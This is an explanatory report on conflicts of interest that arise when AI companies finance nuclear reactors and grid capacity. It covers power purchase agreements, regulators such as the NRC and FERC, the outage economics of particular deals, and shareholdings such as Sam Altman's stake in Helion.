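# Conflicts of interest when AI developers finance the power plants and grids they run on

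## Why AI developers pay for power plants, and what counts as a conflict of interest

An AI developer is a company that builds or runs large AI models, such as Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI. These companies need so much electricity that several of them no longer just buy it from the local utility. Since 2024 some have signed twenty-year contracts for the output of nuclear reactors, including a closed reactor that its owner is reopening for Microsoft. Some have invested in firms that design new reactors, and most bargain with utilities over when and how their data centres will connect to the grid. Public agencies oversee these plants and wires, which also serve homes, hospitals and factories. Each deal therefore gives a company that urgently needs power a stake in decisions that other people are supposed to make for other reasons, such as keeping a reactor safe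 or household bills fair. A deal can also influence the AI developer's own decisions, since a company committed to decades of electricity payments has a reason to keep its data centres busy.

### How much electricity AI needs

A megawatt (MW) is a million watts, and a gigawatt (GW) is a thousand megawatts. The average US household uses about 10,500 kilowatt-hours a year, according to *Energy use in homes* from the US Energy Information Administration (EIA), so one megawatt supplied all year is enough for roughly 830 homes, and one gigawatt for about 830,000. A large nuclear reactor produces about a gigawatt.

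The biggest AI data centres now draw about as much power as one such reactor. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI, puts three American sites at between 824 and 1,037 MW in November 2026 in *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, counting only the computing equipment, not the cooling. The city of San Diego averages about 800 MW. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. Seven sites planned for OpenAI total more than 9 GW, which Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* compares to New York City's peak demand.

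Data centres use a small share of the world's electricity, but they strain power systems in the regions where they are concentrated. The International Energy Agency (IEA), in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, expects data centres of all kinds to use about 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, up from 485 in 2025 (a terawatt-hour is a billion kilowatt-hours). The 2030 figure would be around 3 percent of global demand. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Concentrated siting of AI data centers drives regional power-system stress*, modelled six large technology firms and found that fewer than ten regions, including Virginia, Oregon and Ireland, account for nearly two-thirds of the firms' projected demand. In Ireland, the firms' data centres could use almost half of local generation by 2030.

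The other difficulty is that power plants and grid connections can take longer to build than data centres. Developers took between 1 and 3.6 years from breaking ground to reach a gigawatt at the sites in Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. A new reactor has traditionally taken ten to fifteen years from first plans to operation, according to *Beyond the Hype*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (Pendleton and Schuessler, 2026). The most recent American reactors, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, were finished seven years late and more than $30 billion over budget. Transmission lines and grid connections are also slow to build. Data-centre power demand is growing by 19 percent a year and the grid by 2 percent, according to figures from the insurance broker Howden reported in *A 'mismatch in timing'* (Arshad, 2026).

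Electricity and the memory that goes into AI chips are both in short supply, and the IEA expects the memory shortage to last at least until the end of 2027. But Morales (2026), in *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*, reporting on more recent IEA work, called the grid the main bottleneck, ahead of chips. Some developers try to avoid relying on the grid by burning gas on site, but the IEA calculates that a site relying on its own gas plant must build 30 to 70 percent more generating capacity than it needs, and gas turbines are scarce. The IEA also finds that most data centres would still rather connect to the grid.

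AI developers can find money more easily than power. The largest data-centre owners, known as hyperscalers (Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft), spent $443 billion on data centres in 2025, and Pendleton and Schuessler cite a projection of more than $700 billion for 2026. A company spending on that scale loses far more when a hall of chips sits idle than when it overpays for electricity.

The reason to spend any of the money on nuclear plants is less obvious. Pendleton and Schuessler count at most 13 GW in announced nuclear deals, about half through power purchase agreements (long-term contracts to buy a plant's electricity or its clean-energy credits) and the rest through partnerships with companies whose small reactors do not yet exist commercially. If every project succeeds, the plants will generate about 102 terawatt-hours a year, less than 20 percent of data-centre demand in the two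 researchers' middle projection through 2035. The solar panels that developers planned to install in the United States in 2026 alone would generate roughly as much, allowing for nights and clouds. Judging by the sizes of the individual contracts, about 5 of the 13 GW come from reactors that were already running. TechSpot's *Data centers on track to consume 20% of US power by 2035* (2026) reported a research firm's estimate that US data-centre demand would reach 194 GW by 2035, up 83 percent from the firm's figure the previous December. On that estimate, the nuclear deals would cover perhaps a tenth of demand, or less.

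So the reactors will not end the shortage. They offer steady, carbon-free power at a price fixed for decades, and an early claim on new designs if they work. Hyperscalers mostly want to buy this power rather than own the reactors. When Microsoft announced its reactor deal, *AI Makes Nuclear Viable, Not Yet Inevitable*, a commentary from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, argued that technology companies will pay extra for such power, but neither they nor the utilities want to carry the risk of building a reactor.

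A customer can matter a great deal to a plant without holding its licence or answering to the agency that inspects it. A deal that is tiny relative to AI's total demand can also provide most of one plant's income, so a buyer's share of a plant's revenue is a better guide to its influence than the 13 GW figure.

### Who decides what in the United States

Five kinds of bodies each decide part of these arrangements, and no single agency oversees the whole. Pendleton and Schuessler describe a case for each, all involving AI's demand for power.

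| Body | What it decides | A case involving AI demand |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) | Whether a company may build a reactor, run it, restart it, run it for longer or raise its power; it also inspects reactors | Granted construction permits to Kairos Power, which is developing a reactor to help supply Google's data centres |
| Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) | Terms and prices for wholesale power and for transmission between states | In November 2024 turned down a plan to supply an Amazon data centre directly from the Susquehanna nuclear plant, because other customers might bear the costs |
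| State commissions | Retail electricity rates and, in many states, whether a utility may build a plant | Georgia's commission approved up to 6 GW of new gas plants in December 2025 |
| Grid operators, such as PJM, which covers thirteen states and Washington, DC | Which plants run from hour to hour, how the regional market works, and how new plants connect | PJM's grid will take the output of the Three Mile Island reactor that is reopening for Microsoft |
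| Department of Energy (DOE) | Federal loans and support for energy projects and, recently, approval of some pilot reactors | Lent $1 billion towards the Three Mile Island restart |

The Department of Energy (DOE) promotes nuclear power, and since 1975 a separate agency, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), has regulated it. The DOE's new power to approve pilot reactors weakens that separation.

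The table also leaves out deals that need no regulator's approval. According to Pendleton and Schuessler, Meta's contract with the Clinton plant in Illinois needed no state or federal approval because it is for clean-energy credits and the plant still sells its electricity to the regional market. After FERC's refusal, Amazon and the owner of the Susquehanna plant restructured their deal so that the power would travel over the ordinary grid, which put the deal outside FERC's authority. Companies choose how a deal is structured, and that determines which agency, if any, can review it.

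### What a conflict of interest is

The definition that most institutions now use comes from medicine. In *Understanding financial conflicts of interest* (1993), the political theorist Dennis Thompson distinguished a professional's primary interest, which their duties determine (for a doctor, the patient's health), from secondary interests such as money. A conflict of interest is a set of conditions under which a secondary interest tends to influence judgment about the primary one more than it should. The secondary interest is usually legitimate in itself, since doctors, for example, have to earn a living.

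A committee of the US National Academies later built on Thompson's work with more careful wording. The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest* defines a conflict as "a set of circumstances that creates a risk" of undue influence. The conflict exists whether or not that influence occurs, so saying that someone has one is a judgment about the situation, not the person. The committee chose this approach because outsiders can seldom establish a motive, and the people a decision affects often cannot tell whether it was a good one, or may find out only after the harm. The committee also cites research suggesting that even small gifts can influence people without their noticing.

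The study of data-centre siting by Chen and colleagues has a mild and common kind of conflict of interest. One of its authors works at Meta, which is one of the six firms in the model. The paper discloses the affiliation on its first page, and nothing in it suggests misconduct. But its forecasts depend on chosen growth rates of 15, 25 and 35 percent, and readers cannot know whether the affiliation affected that choice. It isn't even clear which forecast would serve Meta's interest, since a low one calms people who worry about their bills and a high one helps the case for new plants.

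Treating every hard choice as a conflict of interest overuses the idea. The National Academies committee distinguishes conflicts of interest from what it calls a conflict of obligation, in which two real duties conflict. A state commission, for example, must ensure both that there is enough electricity and that rates are fair. Georgia's commissioners may have weighed those duties well or badly when they approved the gas plants, but the conflict between the duties is not evidence of a private interest.

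It is also a mistake to blame AI for conflicts that already existed. Reactor owners have always earned more by running than by stopping, and the managers who decide when to shut down have always known it. The relevant question is how an AI customer changes the pressure to keep running. One large buyer with little tolerance for interruptions might add to it, but a guaranteed income for twenty years might reduce it, because an owner who is not losing money has less reason to skimp on maintenance.

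### When influence becomes capture

Regulatory capture is a stronger charge. It means that regulation has come to serve the industry instead of the public. *The theory of economic regulation* (Stigler, 1971) is the classic source, although it does not contain the phrase, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*. Stigler held that regulation is as a rule "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". One of his examples was the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when railways were losing freight to trucks. Trucks that served two or more railway stations competed with the trains, and Texas and Louisiana allowed them only half the load of trucks that served one.

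In that story, the regulated industry was trucking, not the railways. In nuclear power, AI developers are in a similar position to the railways. The NRC regulates the owners of reactors, while the developers are outsiders with a lot at stake. Carpenter and Moss (2014) note in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* that interests other than the regulated industry can also capture a regulator.

Daniel Carpenter and David Moss demand much stricter proof of capture than Stigler, who thought one could work out a regulation's purpose from who gained by it. They object that almost any rule benefits somebody, so a search for winners will almost always succeed. On their definition, regulation is captured when it is repeatedly turned away from the public interest "by the intent and action of the industry itself". Someone who alleges capture should therefore define the public interest in a way that others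 could dispute, show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry, and show that the industry deliberately sought this shift and plausibly caused a good part of it. Carpenter has since suggested in ProMarket, an online publication on economics and politics, that one can look for the public interest in the laws Congress has passed. For the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), that would be the Atomic Energy Act, which requires the agency to ensure adequate protection of public health and safety.

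Carpenter and Moss admit that this high bar may lead them to miss real cases, but they think false alarms are the more common error at present. An executive order of May 2025 shows why real cases are hard to identify. It required the NRC to decide on applications for new reactors within eighteen months, which suits AI developers very well. It also suits reactor designers, utilities and a president who wants more nuclear power, so we can infer almost nothing about who brought the order about from the benefit to AI developers.

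Capture also comes in degrees. Carpenter and Moss call it weak when industry influence has made regulation worse but the public is still better off with the regulation than without it, and strong when the public would do better to scrap the rules or replace the agency. They expect weak capture to be fairly common. Evidence of weak capture is a reason to repair an agency, though Stigler's followers tended to treat it as a reason to abolish one.

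### Four duties and three questions

Arrangements between AI developers and the power industry put four duties at risk. Regulators owe the public an independent judgment on safety and prices. A plant's owner has to run it safely, which sometimes means shutting it down when electricity is worth most. A utility has a duty to its other customers, who should not end up paying for plants and lines it built for a data centre. Finally, AI developers have a duty to keep their own safety commitments, and several have published conditions under which they would delay or withhold a model. Unlike the other three duties, this one rests mostly on promises that the company made to itself and can rewrite.

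Assessing an arrangement involves finding out who has an interest, how large it is relative to their other interests, and the channel through which it could act. A contract that provides half a plant's income creates a larger interest than a small shareholding in a diversified fund. The channel might be revenue, shares, a job offer, a loan, a campaign donation, or a demand forecast that a utility cannot check. Without a channel, the interest has no way to influence decisions.

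The last question, whether a decision has changed, is the hardest because the answer depends on what would have happened otherwise. Sometimes there is evidence of a change, such as a ruling that departs from the advice of an agency's own staff, a licence condition that disappears between the draft and final version, or a rate that rises for households but not for data centres. FERC's refusal of the Amazon plan is evidence that a regulator was not swayed in one case. Public agencies publish their orders and much of the record behind them, but an AI developer that decides against delaying a model need not disclose that it considered a delay or whether the electricity contract was discussed.

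## How power purchase agreements tie a plant's income to an AI company

Most AI developers with an interest in a working reactor acquired that interest through a power purchase agreement (PPA), which sets a price for many years. A reactor that sells into a regional market without a PPA earns the hourly market price, perhaps $20 per megawatt-hour (MWh) on a mild night and several hundred dollars in a heatwave. A PPA gives the owner a predictable income, much of it from one company whose plans and deadlines the owner knows.

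### What the two sides agree on

The buyer and the plant's owner agree on a price per MWh, which may rise a little each year. If the market price later falls below it, the buyer has overpaid, and if the market price rises above it, the owner has given up the extra income.

Power purchase agreements have to define the quantity of power sold. In a unit-contingent contract, the buyer takes a share of whatever a named reactor produces. When the reactor stops, deliveries and payments stop too, and the buyer gets other power at the market price. In a firm contract, the owner promises a set quantity whether or not the reactor is running, and buys replacement power when it isn't.

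The type of contract changes what an outage costs the owner. Under a unit-contingent contract at $100, the owner loses $100 for every MWh the reactor fails to produce, whatever the market price. Under a firm contract, the owner still collects the $100 but must buy replacement power at the market price, so the outage costs $40 per MWh on an ordinary day and $500 in an emergency. A firm contract therefore gives the owner the strongest reason to keep running when the grid is short of power. An owner with no contract has the same reason, but in an emergency outage it would earn nothing, while an owner with a firm contract would pay out $400 more than it received on every MWh.

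The parties can choose the start date for a plant that is already running, but for a restart or an uprate (an increase in the power a reactor is licensed to produce), the date depends on construction and on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Contracts for capacity that does not exist yet commonly set a target date, a payment the owner owes for lateness, and a final date after which the buyer can cancel. If the payment is zero, the buyer bears most of the cost of a delay. A large payment gives the owner a reason to hurry the work and press the regulator.

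Contracts usually allow for refuelling, which stops most American reactors every eighteen to twenty-four months. Many also require a minimum annual output but excuse the owner for events beyond its control. For safety, the wording of that exception may matter more than the price. If it covers a shutdown that the NRC orders but not one that the owner chooses as a precaution, an owner that stops early pays a penalty it could have avoided by waiting for the order.

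When the companies announced the deals below, they gave the sizes and lengths but not the prices, the penalties for lateness or the treatment of outages. American securities rules also let a company black out parts of a contract it files if those parts are not material to investors and the company treats them as private.

### Buying power, buying credits and trading the price difference

Companies use the term "power purchase agreement" (PPA) for quite different contracts. In the simplest kind, the buyer pays for electricity and receives it, often through a utility. For example, the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federally owned utility, will buy up to 50 MW from a small reactor that Kairos Power is developing, and TVA's grid will supply Google's data centres in Tennessee and Alabama.

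A buyer can also pay only for clean-energy credits, which certify that a plant generated a certain amount of carbon-free electricity. The plant's owner sells the electricity to the regional market and also receives the credit payment. Unless the credit price rises when market prices fall, the owner still carries the risk of low electricity prices.

In a contract for differences, the plant's owner and the buyer exchange money but no electricity. They agree on a price, say $100 per MWh, and the owner sells its power to the market. When the market price is $60, the buyer pays the owner the missing $40. When it is $130, the owner pays the buyer $30. The owner ends up with $100 either way. The buyer purchases its own electricity separately, and if it pays the same market price as the plant receives, its total cost is also $100. But prices differ from place to place. If the data centre pays $90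 in an hour when the plant earns $60, the buyer's total is $130, so the contract does not remove all of its price risk.

You cannot tell from a deal's label what the buyer is getting. Constellation (2025) announced its contract with Meta as a PPA "for the output" of the Clinton plant in Illinois, but Meta is buying credits.

### The Clinton, Vistra and Google deals

Constellation Energy, the largest nuclear operator in the United States, has signed contracts with both Meta and Google. Meta's other large contract for existing reactors is with Vistra, which has plants in Ohio and Pennsylvania.

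| Deal | What the buyer pays for | Size | Length | What remains to be done |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta and Clinton | Clean-energy credits | 1,121 MW | 20 years from June 2027 | A 30 MW uprate |
| Meta and Vistra | Power from running reactors and from uprates | 2,176 MW running, 433 MW new | 20 years | NRC approval of life extensions and uprates |
| Google and Constellation, uprates | Power from added capacity at 11 reactors | 890 MW | 20 years, with the first uprate due in 2028 | Work lasting until as late as 2032 |
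| Google and Constellation, general supply | Power from no particular plant | 2,700 MW | 15 years | No new construction |

Clinton entered service in 1987, according to World Nuclear News' *Meta, Constellation sign 20-year clean power deal*. Pendleton and Schuessler report that Constellation had planned to close it in 2027 for financial reasons. Illinois electricity customers had been supporting the plant through a state programme of zero-emission credits, and Meta's payments start when that programme ends. The reactor can produce 1,092 MW, according to Fox Business' *Meta signs 20-year nuclear power deal with Constellation*, so with the uprate Meta is buying the credits for nearly everything Clinton will generate. The NRC has since approved a longer licence for the plant, Constellation reported with its 2025 results.

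The change relieves Illinois households of a cost, but it also moves the terms out of public view. The state set up its credits by law, whereas Meta and Constellation have not released the financial details of their deal, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta signs 20-year deal for nuclear energy in central Illinois*. Suppose Clinton's electricity sells for $40 per MWh. Meta would provide a third of the plant's revenue if it paid $20 for each credit, but only a ninth if it paid $5. Without knowing the price, outsiders cannot measure how much the plant depends on Meta.

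Joseph Dominguez, Constellation's chief executive, has said that Meta asked why anyone would let such a valuable plant close. According to his account, reported by Utility Dive, Meta then decided that backing existing plants was "just as impactful as finding new sources of energy". Dominguez represents the seller, and his account doesn't establish whether Clinton would have closed without Meta. Demand for nuclear power has risen since. According to Nuclear News' *Second-quarter updates from Constellation* (2026), the company signed contracts for another 920 MW in the second quarter of 2026, about 890 MW of it from existing plants. The only customer Dominguez named was Walmart, which will take 176 MW from the Dresden plant. With demand this high, Constellation could probably have found another buyer for Clinton's power, which also limits Meta's leverage over the company.

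Meta's contract with Vistra depends more directly on a regulator, because it is contingent on the NRC approving both life extensions and uprates for the reactors. About five-sixths of the 2.6 GW comes from reactors that are already running, and the rest from uprates. Pendleton and Schuessler think the assured demand should help support these steps. It can help pay for them, but it should not influence the NRC's judgement of whether the reactors are safe to run longer and at higher output. The contract makes approval worth more to Vistra and gives Meta a reason to want it too. The Department of Energy may also soon have money at stake, because it has offered Vistra a conditional loan of up to $4.3 billion for uprates and modernisation, according to Industrial Info Resources' *Constellation's Deal with Google to Boost Nuclear Capacity*.

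Google's October 2026 agreement with Constellation is larger, but most of it pays for plants that already exist. BNN Bloomberg's *Google enters massive 3.6-GW power deal with Constellation Energy* (2026) reported a total of 3,590 MW, about a quarter of it from new nuclear capacity. The remaining 2,700 MW comes from no specific plant and gives Constellation's operating plants a dependable income. The $4.3 billion in the coverage is the amount Constellation will invest, not a payment from Google, according to World Nuclear News' *Google and Oracle deals support long-term US plant operations* (2026).

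A rough calculation shows why Constellation wanted a contract before spending that much. At 93 percent of full output, 890 MW yields about 7.25 million MWh a year. To recover $4.3 billion over twenty years with an 8 percent annual return, Constellation would need about $438 million a year, or $60 per MWh, before paying for any extra fuel or staff. Few owners would bet that the market will pay that for two decades. In *Why we're backing America's existing nuclear plants*, Corio (2026), Google's head of energy and power, calls Google the "anchor customer" for the uprates and says that other grid customers will bear none of the cost.

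An owner can get more electricity from the same heat by fitting a more efficient turbine, but raising the reactor's heat output requires a licence change from the NRC. Corio mentions turbines, steam generators and digital controls but doesn't say how much of the 890 MW would come from each method. Some of the permissions may be a long way off. ANS's *Constellation, Walmart sign PPA for Dresden* reported that the NRC's calendar of expected uprate applications listed only one from Constellation, for an undisclosed reactor, due in the last quarter of 2026.

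Google is also becoming a supplier to the plants. Under a five-year technology agreement, Constellation will use Google's Gemini AI to speed up the planning of uprates, streamline construction and "optimize plant output", in Corio's words. The announcement does not suggest that the software will control a reactor. But electricity buyers do not ordinarily provide the seller's planning tools, and Google benefits if those tools favour more output sooner. Constellation also has a commercial reason to avoid criticising software from one of its biggest customers.

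Other deals follow the same pattern. Amazon signed a twenty-year contract a week before Google did, supporting a 190 MW expansion of the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland. Constellation thus contracted for almost 1.1 GW of expansions within a week, according to Walton (2026), in *Constellation, Google strike 890-MW nuclear deal in PJM*. In Finland, Google has agreed to buy up to half the capacity of the Loviisa plant. Oracle's planned purchase from the Point Beach plant in Wisconsin needs approval from the state's Public Service Commission before it takes effect.

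AI developers as a group matter a great deal to Constellation, although no single buyer dominates the company. Microsoft, Meta and Google have together signed for about 5.5 GW of its power, including the reactor it is restarting for Microsoft. Constellation's reactors produced an average of about 20 GW in the second quarter of 2026. Once the restart and uprates are complete, the three companies' contracts will equal roughly a quarter of its nuclear output, although it could supply part of Google's 2.7 GW from its gas plants.

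### What a day offline costs

Constellation is restarting a reactor of about 835 MW for Microsoft. This example assumes that the reactor averages 90 percent of full output over the year and that Microsoft pays $100 per MWh. The price is illustrative because the companies have not published the real one.

835 MW × 0.9 × 8,760 hours = about 6.58 million MWh a year (6.58 TWh)

6.58 million MWh × $100 = about $658 million a year

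If the reactor would otherwise have run at full power, each day offline loses the owner about $2 million in revenue (835 megawatts × 24 hours × $100 per megawatt-hour). An unplanned thirty-day outage loses about $60 million. The owner saves very little in return, because fuel is a small part of a reactor's costs and it still has to pay staff, guards and maintenance crews.

The contract increases what the owner loses for each day the plant is offline, but it also leaves the owner with more profit to absorb those losses. Suppose the plant costs $260 million a year to run, whether or not it generates. With no contract and a market price of $45, the owner earns $296 million, makes a profit of $36 million and loses $0.9 million for each extra day offline, so forty extra days would wipe out the profit. With the $100 contract, each extra day offline costs more than twice as much, but the profit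 is $398 million and it would take almost 200 days to wipe it out.

Which effect is stronger depends on who is deciding. A manager whose bonus depends on this month's output will notice the $2 million. A board deciding whether to replace a worn steam generator will look at the annual profit and the next twenty years, and the contract makes that decision easier.

The extra profit helps the owner absorb an outage only if the owner keeps it. A twenty-year contract with Google or Microsoft is excellent security for a loan, and an owner that borrows against it has to make repayments whether or not the plant runs. If repayments took $300 million of the $398 million, 49 days offline would use up the rest, only slightly longer than the forty days with no contract. Judging the pressure on a plant therefore requires knowing how much its owner has borrowed as well as the contract price.

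### Who needs the plant to start on time

A delay can cost the buyer far more than the owner. Suppose the computing equipment for a one-gigawatt data centre costs $30 billion and loses its value evenly over five years. Enough equipment to use 835 MW then loses about $13.7 million in value each day, whether or not it has electricity. The owner of a late plant forgoes about $2 million a day. If the twenty-year term begins with the first delivery, the owner will collect that money at the end, but the buyer cannot get back the months its chips sat idle.

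That comparison assumes that the data centre has no other source of power, but in most of these deals it has one. If the Clinton plant stopped for a month, Meta would lose credits and its data centres would run as usual. Google will receive the last of its uprated capacity as late as 2032, when it will probably have replaced most of the chips it is buying now. A delay would expose Google to market prices for a while and embarrass it, because it has promised to add supply to the grid. The pressure is much greater where a data centre draws power directly from the plant, or where a utility will not connect the data centre until new capacity is ready.

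Delays also cost the owners of uprates money. On the assumptions above, Constellation needs about $1.2 million a day to recover its $4.3 billion, and lenders expect interest even if the turbines arrive late.

Buyers in a hurry therefore prefer plants that already run. Dominguez told investors in August 2026 that existing plants would be the "bedrock" of the early data economy, because nobody could build it if every data centre had to wait for a new power plant. But a contract with an existing plant adds nothing to the total supply. *Constellation pursues hybrid capacity contracts alongside nuclear uprates* (Martucci, 2026) reports that in November Constellation began offering contracts that combine its existing plants with new batteries, generation and demand response (payments to customers who cut their use at busy times). These contracts could also reduce the pressure to keep a reactor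 running, because its owner could draw on the other resources during a short outage.

### The case for long contracts

Defenders of these contracts argue that low prices are a greater danger to a reactor than a demanding customer. Exelon, from which Constellation later split off, closed the Three Mile Island unit in 2019 because it was losing money, and Clinton was also headed for closure. An owner that expects to close a plant in two years has little reason to replace ageing equipment or train new staff, while an owner with twenty years of income ahead benefits from replacing parts early. Constellation also says that the Meta contract preserves 1,100 jobs at Clinton. Talen Energy, which supplies Amazon from its Susquehanna plant in Pennsylvania, now sells about half of its output under long-term contracts, which makes it less exposed to price swings and less reliant on federal tax credits.

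On maintenance and investment, I cannot find a good rebuttal to this argument based on the incentives alone, and the arithmetic above supports it as long as the owner does not borrow too heavily.

It is less informative about daily decisions, such as whether to stop a reactor immediately to inspect a leaking valve. Those decisions depend on how much the plant must pay under the contract for the lost hours.

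Defenders can also point out that the buyers prefer to be customers and have stayed out of operations. According to Pendleton and Schuessler, Microsoft said in 2024 that it did not intend to own or run power plants. A customer does not give orders in the control room. It also has a selfish reason to want a careful operator, since the public rarely assigns blame for an accident according to who was responsible, and Meta or Google could be blamed too. But if a customer pressed an owner to hurry, the NRC might never find out, because it inspects only the owner.

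Operating records cannot yet show whether AI contracts make operators more or less willing to take reactors offline. According to Nuclear News, Constellation's reactors had 86 days of planned refuelling outages in the second quarter of 2026, up from 41 a year earlier, and 20 days of other outages, down from 22. Neither change is good evidence of the contracts' influence, because refuelling follows a fixed cycle, a two-day difference is tiny, and most of the AI contracts had not started. Meta's payments for Clinton begin in June 2027, Google's first uprate is due in 2028, and the contracts that Constellation signed that quarter start between 2029 and 2032.

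The companies could publish the clause that determines whether a plant's owner pays a penalty for a precautionary shutdown. That would settle the question sooner and reveal nothing about the price.

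## Shareholdings that put the same people on both sides

A company that buys a reactor's power benefits once the reactor delivers, but a shareholder in the reactor company can benefit years earlier, because the shares rise on good news such as a permit, a grant or a large order from a famous customer. Some AI developers and their executives can create that news by placing the order. Large shareholders also often get seats on the board, where they help make decisions that a customer would only hear about.

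### AI companies that own part of their suppliers

Amazon is both a shareholder in X-energy and a customer. X-energy, a Maryland company, designs a small gas-cooled reactor, the Xe-100, which would produce 80 MW. Amazon backed the company in October 2024 and took two seats on its board, according to *Amazon-backed nuclear reactor group X-energy files for IPO*. X-energy went public in April 2026 and raised $1.02 billion. The Next Web's *Amazon-backed nuclear startup X-Energy raises $1.02 billion in IPO* (2026) reported that Amazon had led a $500 million private funding round and made a binding commitment to buy up to 5 GW by 2039, which would take more than sixty of the reactors. Because X-energy has not built a reactor yet, Amazon's order does much to persuade other investors that the company has a future, which benefits Amazon as a shareholder.

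The words "up to" matter because they leave room for Amazon to buy less. At Cascade, the first Amazon-backed plant, in Washington State, Amazon has a right to buy power from the first 320 MW, according to Voltgrid News' *Energy Northwest Cascade SMR* (2026). That right has value, but it does not oblige Amazon to buy the power if it turns out to be too expensive. Investors who valued X-energy on 5 GW of firm sales would have overestimated what Amazon owes at Cascade. By 30 November 2026, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had no permit application for the plant.

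Amazon also pays for some early project work. In October 2026 X-energy (2026) announced that Amazon would provide development capital for a proposed 960 MW plant in Indiana with the utility American Electric Power. If the utility later asks a state commission to approve the plant, the commission should know that Amazon, a shareholder in the reactor's designer, helped finance the plant's development.

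Other technology companies have simpler arrangements. Nvidia's venture arm joined a 2025 funding round for TerraPower, the reactor company that Bill Gates founded. Nvidia has no plant to run, but a shortage of power limits how many of its chips customers can use. Meta agreed in January 2026 to pay in advance for power from Oklo, which plans to build and run small reactors. Prepayment gives Meta no vote at Oklo, though a young company may listen to whoever is funding it. Alphabet went furthest, agreeing in December 2025 to buy Intersect, which develops power plants alongside data centres, for $4.75 billion. As sole owner, Alphabet would have no other shareholders to cheat, but it would also have no independent supplier who might refuse an unreasonable deadline.

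### Sam Altman, Helion and OpenAI

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, owns about a third of Helion, which is trying to generate electricity from nuclear fusion, something no company has yet done commercially. He became Helion's chairman in 2015 and invested $375 million in it in 2021. GeekWire reported that he confirmed the size of his stake in May 2026, while testifying in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, and that the stake was worth about $1.65 billion in late 2025.

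OpenAI and Helion signed an agreement in 2024 that gave OpenAI a chance to buy power later, and a second in March 2026. OpenAI had bought no power by the time of the trial. The Next Web's *OpenAI is in talks to buy fusion energy from Helion* reported that the talks in March covered 5 GW by 2030 and 50 GW by 2035, citing a single source quoted by Axios.

Altman left Helion's board that month but kept the shares and promised to stay out of negotiations, according to Reuters' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman exits Helion Energy's board as firms explore partnership* (2026). Altman had also left Oklo's board in 2025. Leaving a board removes one conflict, since a director owes loyalty to the company and Altman also sits on OpenAI's board. The shares still create a conflict, and Altman acknowledged this in a post quoted by Business Today (2026). The post said that the change would make governance easier but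 that Altman would "still be recused from negotiations" because of the financial interest.

Asked in court about his recusal, Altman said it applied to "the decision to proceed and the final approval of terms". That leaves out most of what happens before a decision, including who suggests the deal. In May 2026 the House Oversight Committee (2026) wrote to Altman about a Wall Street Journal report that he had proposed that OpenAI invest about $500 million in Helion at a valuation of roughly $35 billion, more than six times its previous value. On paper, the deal would have raised the value of Altman's stake from $1.65 billion to about $10 billion, while OpenAI would have received less than 1.5 percent of the company. According to the same report, some employees avoided the Slack channel about the idea because they worried that their comments might end up in court.

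OpenAI did not go ahead. 新智元's *奥特曼私人提款机曝光，OpenAI埋6650亿暗雷* (2026), a Chinese article openly hostile to Altman, attributes this to protests inside the company. If so, the staff's discomfort was the check that worked, rather than the formal recusal. Mathur's *Nuclear startup Helion hits $15.5 billion valuation in latest funding round* (2026) reports that other investors valued Helion at $15.5 billion in June, less than half the proposed figure. Even that price came from a round led by Thrive Capital, which is also a major investor in OpenAI.

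Some of this has innocent explanations. OpenAI does need power, and Microsoft agreed to buy electricity from Helion in 2023, so someone without shares in Helion could also think it worth a bet. Helion told GeekWire that Altman had recused himself and had left the board to let the companies explore a partnership. But Altman has no direct stake in OpenAI and only an indirect one through the start-up investor Y Combinator, as Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reported. He would probably gain if OpenAI overpaid Helion, whereas a chief executive who owned a large part of OpenAI would lose money.

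The trial did not settle whether OpenAI handled this properly. The jury sided with OpenAI and the judge dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*, but those claims concerned OpenAI's change from a charity into a business.

OpenAI is incorporated in Delaware, where the law protects a deal with an interested director if other directors who know the facts approve it in good faith. That protection relies on those directors being independent in practice. OpenAI has an audit committee to review such conflicts, but the House letter notes that the company had not disclosed details about it. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, holds stakes in two start-ups that Altman backed and a share of Altman's family fund, which leaves fewer people at the company with no interest in such deals.

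Securities law also requires a listed American company to report any transaction above $120,000 in which a director, an executive, a large shareholder or a close relative has a material interest. In June 2026, OpenAI filed preliminary paperwork for a stock-market listing, AP (2026) reported. Six Republican state attorneys general have asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to look at Altman's dealings before the listing, according to The Decoder's *Sam Altman's personal investments face political scrutiny ahead of OpenAI's planned IPO*. They point out that pension funds would end up owning OpenAI automatically through index funds. The required disclosures would show the pension funds that a Helion contract exists and who benefits, but not which cheaper offers OpenAI had turned down.

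### What the law requires of officials

Federal executive-branch officials face a stricter rule, and breaking it is a crime. Section 208 of Title 18 of the US Code bars them from taking part "personally and substantially" in a particular matter in which they know they have a financial interest. Recommending and advising both count as taking part. If this law had covered Altman's job at OpenAI, proposing the Helion investment would have been enough to break it, whoever made the final decision.

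Energy Secretary Chris Wright used to sit on Oklo's board. Oklo told ProPublica, an investigative newsroom, that he stepped down when he was confirmed. Oklo is one of about a dozen companies in a Department of Energy (DOE) programme for testing new reactor designs. If Wright personally approved Oklo's place in the programme, that would raise the question of whether he broke Section 208.

The law applies to Wright as an executive-branch official. It covers particular matters, such as choosing a named company for a government programme, but not a speech in favour of nuclear power. It also requires personal and substantial participation, which would include approving the choice but not merely running the department while somebody else chose. Finally, it requires a financial interest, which can be the official's own or that of a spouse, a minor child, a business partner, or any organisation the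 official currently serves as a director or employee. Oklo's interest would have counted as Wright's own if Wright had still been on the board. Because Wright had left, there could have been a crime only if Wright or someone else on that list still owned Oklo shares or options.

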